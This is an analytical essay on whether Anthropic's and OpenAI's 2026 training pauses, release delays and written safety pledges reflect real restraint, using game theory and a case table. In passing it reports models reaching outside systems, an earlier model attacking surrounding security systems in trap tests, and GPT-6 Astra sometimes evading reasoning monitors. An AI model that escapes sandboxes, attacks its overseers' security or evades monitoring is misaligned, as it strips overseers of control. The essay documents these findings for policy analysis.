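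**Google** endorsed pacing through Hassabis but kept developing. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and at first gave access only to a restricted group. In late October Mowshowitz described the model as still under evaluation. He guessed it was no match for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, because people would otherwise have heard a lot about it. If he was right, Google gave up less by waiting than it would have with the strongest model on the market. The limited first release may have been caution or just an ordinary product launch, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing what Google would have done otherwise.

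The same goes for xAI. Musk's endorsement was the statement "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions it alongside the $20 billion that xAI had raised to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay. One is to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The other is to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. He says that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred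 prompted the decision.

Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects went on. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

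Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, which supports his view. A delay to the next model should hurt a company that depends so heavily on new ones.

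Anthropic may recover some of the six weeks, however, by using the time and the chips for post-training on models it has already pretrained. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another, RogerDearnaley, defends the delay as one of several costly steps but suspects the timing was convenient. OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its safety problems, and Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind because American ones had made their models harder to distil. A leading company loses little of its lead by waiting when its rivals are also slowed.

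Transferring staff to security work also takes them away from other projects. By Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 people transferred are about 2% of its staff. Because they are senior, that percentage understates the loss to other projects, but their security work also benefits the company directly.

**Would an opportunist have done it?** An opportunist wants to protect its trade secrets at least as much as a committed developer does. A rival that stole the weights would get the result of the whole training run, so better security is a good investment whatever a developer thinks about the dangers of AI. The time spent on alignment is stronger evidence of commitment, but outsiders don't know how much of the six-week delay went to alignment and how much to security.

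Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, but Anthropic had spent the preceding months discovering how many weaknesses its systems had. That does not necessarily contradict him, but finding thousands of security flaws could push a company to wait almost as strongly as a break-in would. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times circumstances force its hand in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a voluntary pause from a forced one.

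### The schedule that nobody outside had seen

The sharpest criticism of the delay comes from the blog Tech Trenches, which argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company wrote the plan, changed it and will decide for itself when its security is good enough. The delay shows restraint only if Anthropic would otherwise have started training sooner, and only Anthropic knows whether it would have.

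One reply is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a legal document. On 26 October it publicly filed its S-1, the registration statement an American company needs before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV, Anthropic stated in the risk factors section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Tech Trenches, a blog, quotes the length of the delay as "more than a month". Its author acknowledges that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and therefore believes that Anthropic did delay something.

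The date of the filing also slightly strengthens Anthropic's case. Anthropic filed before November began, so it cannot have invented the delay afterwards to excuse a missed start. It might still have known in October that late chips, unfinished data or some other problem would keep it from being ready in November. If the delay had concealed such a problem, the prospectus could have misled investors, so Anthropic had a reason to describe the cause honestly. The penalty for misleading investors resembles the tied hands of the previous section, since the company faces it only if it has lied.

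But the filing only partly supports the essay. As reported, it gives theft as the reason and doesn't mention alignment, which Amodei added five weeks later. The reports also don't mention the original November date. NDTV's headline describes Anthropic as "halting" training, but by the company's own account it postponed a run that had not begun, which is less disruptive than stopping one halfway.

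Staff could also expose a false account of the delay. More than 100 people have changed jobs because of the new priorities, and many others must know when the run was due to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. A lie known to so many people would be risky, but an exaggeration is safer because a planned date is often uncertain even to those who set it.

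Another commenter, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would fake a pause, because he would be throwing away trust for very little gain. Afterimage makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain would be much larger. Afterimage therefore defends the present delay as honest but concedes the sceptic's point about the future.

### The fourteen-day wait

The November essay also introduced a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Mathur report that Amodei describes the rule as an experiment that the company may extend.

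The rule is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build the next. If researchers have two weeks to examine a model before it contributes to its successor, they may catch a fault before the successor inherits it. The rule also addresses the gap left by the Mythos case, because it restrains what the company does for its own benefit and out of customers' sight.

A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic loses little research by waiting, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, a fourteen-day wait would lose about a day and a half of work. If it would make research 50% faster, the wait would lose a week. The rule would become a better test of commitment as the improvement from one model to the next grew, because Anthropic would lose more work by following it. Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of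 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic has so far imposed on itself.

The exemption is the rule's weak point because a researcher who uses the new model to clean training data for safety reasons may also make the next model more capable, and Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Tech Trenches objects that the essay names nobody who will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Customers couldn't tell if a company broke the rule. Until somebody inspects those records, the rule is evidence only of what Anthropic says it intends.

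### Money, liability and publicity

Critics of the leading companies suspect that restraint is more a matter of business than of conscience. Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The first pacing essay came out on 12 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later. The public filing followed on 26 October, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The stock market debut was on 19 November, and the second essay came out on 30 November. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes how soon Opus 5.5 followed the call to slow down.

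Tech Trenches argues from this calendar that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches or financing events, though it admits it cannot prove anyone timed them. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has ten launches and financing events in a year, and a critic counts any warning published within two weeks before or after one. If the events are spread out, these windows cover about 40 of 52 weeks, so a warning published on a random day has roughly a three-in-four chance of being counted.

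The releases are a more serious matter. Anthropic mostly postponed a future model and the general release of some newer ones, while it kept releasing the products that brought in revenue before the listing. A company that wanted to look careful at the least cost would delay something customers were not yet expecting, but so might a company that sincerely believed the next generation was the dangerous one.

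The share price doesn't establish how investors saw the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a loss. But the blog also reports that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which is another likely cause of the rise. Investors had also been able to read about the delay for a month by then.

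In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less careful rivals, and that pauses in training could delay revenue. In the essay, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership. The two descriptions are compatible, but the warning to investors is somewhat better evidence that restraint costs something, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate its handicaps. It does, however, have a legal reason to list every handicap it can think of, and Anthropic's list fills 94 pages.

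Those pages also contain a selfish motive for holding back. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic might be unable to insure itself against such an incident, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it may face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A developer that must pay for its own disasters has good reason to test a model longer, even if it has no moral commitment to restraint. This is welcome to anyone who mainly wants the model tested, and the incentive may strengthen as models become more dangerous. But it fails if expected profit grows faster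 than expected damages, or if the damages would exceed what the company could pay.

Motives are just as hard to separate at OpenAI. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic. Both reasons may be true, but the second is enough to explain the decision, so the decision gives an outside observer little evidence for the first.

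A desire for publicity explains the announcements better than it explains the delays. A company that wanted only headlines could have published the essays and trained on schedule, without moving more than 100 people. Mythos was a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay if Amodei's estimate is anywhere near right, and it had a product, users and a release date that outsiders could see. It remains the strongest support for the view that costly pauses reveal commitment, though a profit-seeking leader might have made the same choice.

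### The pauses and delays compared

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | What went on | Who has confirmed it | Would an opportunist have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | The model's cyber abilities | General release | Access for selected partners | Anthropic gave the dates; partners used the model | Possibly, while it was well ahead |
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, released from 3 September | OpenAI | Very likely |
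| Anthropic, summer | Models reached outside systems | Some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training and products | Anthropic, including in its prospectus | Very likely |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales of released models | OpenAI | Very likely |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Internal test results | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Wall Street Journal report | Likely, since the fault also hurt the product |
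| Meta's Muse, disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Release of the model | Meta's advertising business | Meta | Hard to judge without the original date |
| Anthropic's next model, November to January or later | A higher security and alignment standard, by its own account | Start of pretraining | Smaller research projects; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, in its prospectus and Amodei's essay | Likely for the security work, less so for the alignment work |
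| Fourteen-day wait, announced 30 November | Concern about models that build their successors | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Safety and security work with the new model; all work with older ones | Anthropic | Yes, while the wait is cheap and nobody checks it |

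## The view that restraint conditional on rivals can be durable

Defenders of conditional restraint argue that a company is most likely to break an unconditional promise to slow down when a rival is racing ahead, because keeping it then does the company the most harm. A promise to slow down only if rivals do would not bind the company in that case. Sceptics may regard this exception as a defect, but the company can keep its word for as long as its rivals also hold back, perhaps for decades. If this is right, outsiders need to know less about a developer's character and more about its rivals.

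### Slowing down as a stag hunt

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Neither has any reason to leave a hunt that the other has joined, so each worries only about whether the other will join.

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, and its rival's payoffs are symmetric.

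| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **The developer races** | 3 | 2 |

The developer does best by copying its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A selfish developer would slow if it were 70% sure its rival would too, and race if it were only 60% sure.

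If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because better models speed up research and make a short lead more valuable, racing yields 5 rather than 4 against a slow rival, and still yields 2 rather than 0 against a fast one. Both developers will race, though each would prefer that both slowed. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither developer's values have changed. The shift can also be gradual. With a reward of 3.5, a developer must be 80% sure that its rival will slow to justify slowing itself, and with a reward of 4 it must be certain. So the power shift that undermines a lone promise can also undermine a conditional one.

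Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that people are too quick to treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects the second to rush, it has good reason to rush too. But if the second is holding back, the first would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction by rushing, and winning may not be worth that.

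Carlsmith's conclusion depends heavily on the 10% figure. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 45%, a country that badly wanted to win might accept the extra five percentage points of risk. The players must also agree that the danger is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a player who doesn't believe in it may race whatever the others do, and may not want a joint slowdown. He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a developer that races because it expects its rivals to race gives them a reason to do so.

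Conditional restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves. Suppose they choose each year whether to slow down or race, and each slows down until the other races, then races in every later year. With a reward of 5, a developer that breaches gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. Breaching is worthwhile only if the developer values each year's payoff at less than a third of the previous year's. A company that expects to be in business for decades will probably keep its commitment, unless it thinks a one-year lead would decide the race.

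Extra rivals make restraint harder. Suppose one racing company is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each of four rivals will independently slow with probability 0.9. The chance that all four slow is 0.66, just short of the two-thirds required in the original game.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a nearly unconditional promise and became a conditional one. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If the company's ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling" or delay their release. Anthropic expected the safeguards for the next level, ASL-3, to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter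 within a year or two.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom".

The policy contained an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have met that description.

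The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the exception became much broader. Under a footnote in version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

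In the main text of version 2.1, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. Anyone who read only the main text would have thought the promise firmer than it was. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

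### Version 3.0 and the lead condition

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

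The unilateral part has substance. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it would grade in public. One goal was to match or beat the combined ability of its outside bug bounty participants to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But the company calls these targets public goals rather than hard commitments, and it no longer promises to delay a model if it misses one.

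The promise to delay now appears only in an appendix on competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
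| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor is close, and strong evidence of its safety is missing | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other two. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

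The lead condition, in the first row, commits Anthropic to what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead uses up its lead working on safety. As he points out, this can last only as long as the lead does. The profit-seeking leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model would pause on much the same terms, so an opportunist that shared Anthropic's view of the danger could agree to the lead condition without giving up anything it wanted.

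The second row is the stag hunt's condition, since Anthropic will be careful if all the others are. The last row describes the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is probably the most dangerous of the three. In that situation, the company may continue but must explain itself. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

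### When the lead condition begins to apply

The lead condition applies only once Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, so the definition of "highly capable model" determines when the promise begins. Anthropic revised that definition twice in five months.

In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic (2026) said this meant doubling the pace of overall progress, not the productivity of researchers, and called the change a clarification. Doubling researchers' productivity would be easier, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments.

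Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to run at double its expected rate and double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The second route also requires that automation be a plausible cause of much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

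The second test can miss a large change. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress would continue at its old speed, so Anthropic wouldn't regard the threshold as crossed. The company says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress would be a reason to expect further steady progress. The test is a sensible way to look for runaway acceleration, but a poor measure of how dangerous the models already are.

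The first test is demanding too. In version 2.1, a model that could do the job of one entry-level remote researcher already required ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. That threshold had a different purpose, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a model could now do most of Anthropic's research without triggering the lead condition. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

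The April revision also made explicit that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and by July the company was promising to "strongly consider" doing so. Neither wording requires Anthropic to pause in those cases.

### Broken promise or corrected mistake?

Some of the angriest critics of version 3.0 had believed the old policy was binding. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They had also told him to hold the company to it. In his view, a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can simply change the commitment. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, and thought people had made career decisions because of that promise.

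A third critic questioned the distinction between careful and careless developers, on which Anthropic's argument depends. He asked, in effect, why anyone should still call a company careful if it speeds up to keep pace with a careless one.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the fullest defence. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an obvious interest. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't follow similar rules. But he concedes that it was easy to read the original policy as a binding promise, and wishes it had given that impression less strongly.

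Karnofsky says he wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons, because it required many teams to cooperate on work that some would otherwise have neglected.

For the later safety levels, however, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed thieves in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise can distort the judgement it depends on, because staff who must stop work whenever they conclude that a model is dangerous will feel pressure to conclude that it isn't.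 The argument suits the company, but it is still a serious concern for anyone who wants honest risk assessments.

Carlsmith and Karnofsky disagree more about how rivals would react than about the theory. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. In terms of the game, he puts *p* well below two-thirds. But he declined to name the companies, so readers can't check his estimate against their conduct.

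He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he keeps a private document describing them. It may help Anthropic decide whether to pause, but outsiders can't tell whether those circumstances have arisen.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone. The company had met the ASL-3 standard by itself at "reasonable costs", and it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

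So Anthropic kept the unconditional promise while doing so required little sacrifice, and rewrote it when it expected the sacrifice to grow. Sceptics would predict that, but defenders of conditional restraint can cite the same history, because the mere prospect of a large sacrifice was enough to end the unconditional promise. They still have to show that the replacement will do better, and it does not commit Anthropic to delay in the case that worries the company most.

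The difficulty of making the change also matters, because a promise binds more when it is hard to revise. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Anthropic took a year to complete it. He concludes that "we can revise anytime" describes the process poorly. But all the resistance he describes came from inside the company, and nobody outside it had a veto.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The stag hunt explains why both points can be right. A developer that admits it won't slow down alone gives its rivals accurate information, but it also makes them think it is less likely to slow down at all. If they had put that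 likelihood only just above two-thirds, they may now decide to race.

### What leaders and laggards want from a slowdown

Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both pause for six months, the leader keeps its lead. The laggard can catch up if the leader pauses alone, or if a regulator forbids any model more powerful than the leader's present one. Self-interest therefore gives the leader a reason to favour an equal pause and the laggard a reason to favour a cap on capability. Outsiders can learn more about a company's commitment to restraint when it proposes terms against its own interest than when it says it supports a pause.

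In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That same year he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. Critics call this "pausing from behind". A new company with no model would have lost almost nothing under the pause and could have spent the six months hiring engineers and buying chips. Musk may well have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for years and thousands of people with no AI company signed the same letter. But his signature was no evidence that he would hold back a powerful model once he had one.

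Karnofsky argues that a leader can propose a draw most credibly because it has the best chance of winning. This is persuasive if the leader would give up its advantage in the draw. But a stop that applied equally to everyone might preserve that advantage and spare the leader from having to defend it.

The lead condition can also encourage the race it is supposed to moderate. Only a company that is ahead can use its lead for safety, so a company that takes the condition seriously has a reason to get ahead. Carlsmith warns that if everyone races to gain such a lead, nobody may gain much time. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example on the way, and that its rivals copy the speed as well as the example.

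He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and that Amodei admits as much. Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is on Calvin's list, suggests the opposite. The disagreement matters because a company's view of second place affects how much it thinks it would lose by slowing down alone. Carlsmith points out that a developer that drops out of the race can still do safety research and share it. If that raises the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, the developer needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will also slow down, rather than 67%. A company convinced that second place is worthless will need much more reassurance about its rival before it slows down.

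### Pledges that wait for others to sign

A developer can avoid the risk of slowing alone if its pledge takes effect only once its rivals have signed too. In the original game, it then gets 4 if the rival signs and 2 if the rival doesn't, but never 0. Signing doesn't leave it worse off, so even a company that trusts nobody can sign safely. But if the reward for racing alone is 5, each signatory would gain by cheating while the other keeps its word, so the pledge depends on detecting cheating quickly. Companies that agree to hold back products may also face antitrust problems.

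OpenAI made another kind of conditional pledge in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This pledge goes further than Anthropic's lead condition because it covers the case where the company making the pledge is behind. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily conclude that its rival wasn't.

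Employees can make conditional pledges too. An engineer who resigns in protest loses a salary and probably changes nothing, but several hundred who promise to leave together can halt a project. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board members who had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman was back within days. The employees weren't asking for restraint, and they risked little because they had been promised jobs elsewhere. Employees who pledged to stop work on a dangerous model would risk more, and they would need to know when a model had become dangerous.

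Since July, Anthropic has had to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all regular-clearance staff as before. It says that a growing company must restrict its most sensitive information, and the other staff still receive lightly redacted reports. Even so, a group of employees that wanted to act on the complete evidence might now include fewer people who had seen it.

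### What would make a condition testable

Outsiders can hold a developer to a conditional promise only if they can tell whether its condition has been met. That requires a public trigger, a way of measuring where rivals stand, and a named judge who doesn't work for the company.

Anthropic's lead condition has a published trigger, but Anthropic decides whether a model has reached it. The condition is vaguer about rivals, since Anthropic puts no numbers on "soon" or "significant lead". Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. This uncertainty is partly unavoidable because a rival may keep its best model for internal use.

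Most of the people who judge Anthropic's risk assessments are insiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public but can't order a delay.

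How the rule treats unclear evidence may matter even more, because the evidence will often be unclear. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Under the opposite rule, it would have to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. The two rules give the same answer when rivals' positions are known, but when they aren't, only the second requires delay.

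A more testable promise might commit a developer not to begin any training run above a stated amount of compute while its best released model leads every rival's by at least five points on a named public index. An outside evaluator would publish the scores each month, and an inspector would confirm the compute. Outsiders would then know when the promise applied and whether the developer had kept it. The rule would still miss unreleased models, and developers could learn to raise or lower their scores on purpose.

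Karnofsky would object that a precise rule can force a company into a costly pause that nobody thinks wise. He has a point, particularly about rules meant to last many years in a fast-changing industry. A developer could reduce this risk by making the promise for six months at a time and announcing in advance the date when it would renew it or let it lapse. It could still drop the promise on that date, but it would have to do so publicly.

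## Whether written safety pledges held once models reached their thresholds

A pledge about future models is tested when somebody builds one. The developer may keep the pledge at a real sacrifice, keep it because doing so requires little sacrifice, or break it. It may also have already rewritten the pledge to avoid the test. Before reaching the safety levels that would have been hardest to meet, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. OpenAI's pledge was tested in the summer of 2026, when the company found that GPT-6 Astra could attack well-defended computer systems on its own.

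### What OpenAI had promised

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

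A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

The framework lists the safeguards that OpenAI must have for High models. For Critical models, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it was promising to stop, work out the rules and then continue. It also promised to protect a Critical model during development, even one it never meant to release, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

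OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the thresholds as tied to specific operational commitments. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it left open how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation under the oversight of a board committee, and nobody outside the company has a veto.

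### What OpenAI did with Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said staff would have to wait for as long as the upgrades took. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. If an alarm suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call were expected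 to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models were using.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed Astra at the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. Among other things, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The post also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI began the release two days later but withheld the strongest cyber features from most users, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would.

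### Whether OpenAI halted

OpenAI stopped some work on Astra but never all of it. In its defence, the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company introduced stricter ones as soon as it suspected that Astra might be Critical. But on 18 August it described requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks. If the standard was incomplete on 7 August, then on a strict reading of the framework, all development of Astra should have stopped until the standard was finished.

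OpenAI could also argue that the halt did not apply in August, because Astra was then only possibly Critical. By the time the company made the finding official, it had declared the safeguards ready, so on this reading it never had to halt. Building safeguards before a model's status is certain is sensible, and OpenAI is supposed to start early under the framework. But a company that decides when its own finding becomes official can always finish its safeguards first, and the clause will then rarely force a halt.

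OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened its framework to allow Astra's release, since in September it was still using the 2025 definition of Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said in August it was rewriting the framework. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI did not publish the expected update in time, so outsiders could read what safeguards it had used but had no Critical standard, written in advance, to compare them with.

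Whether the safeguards were good enough is a matter of judgement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none.

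But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. That caution is correct, and it applies to the results OpenAI relied on when it approved the release.

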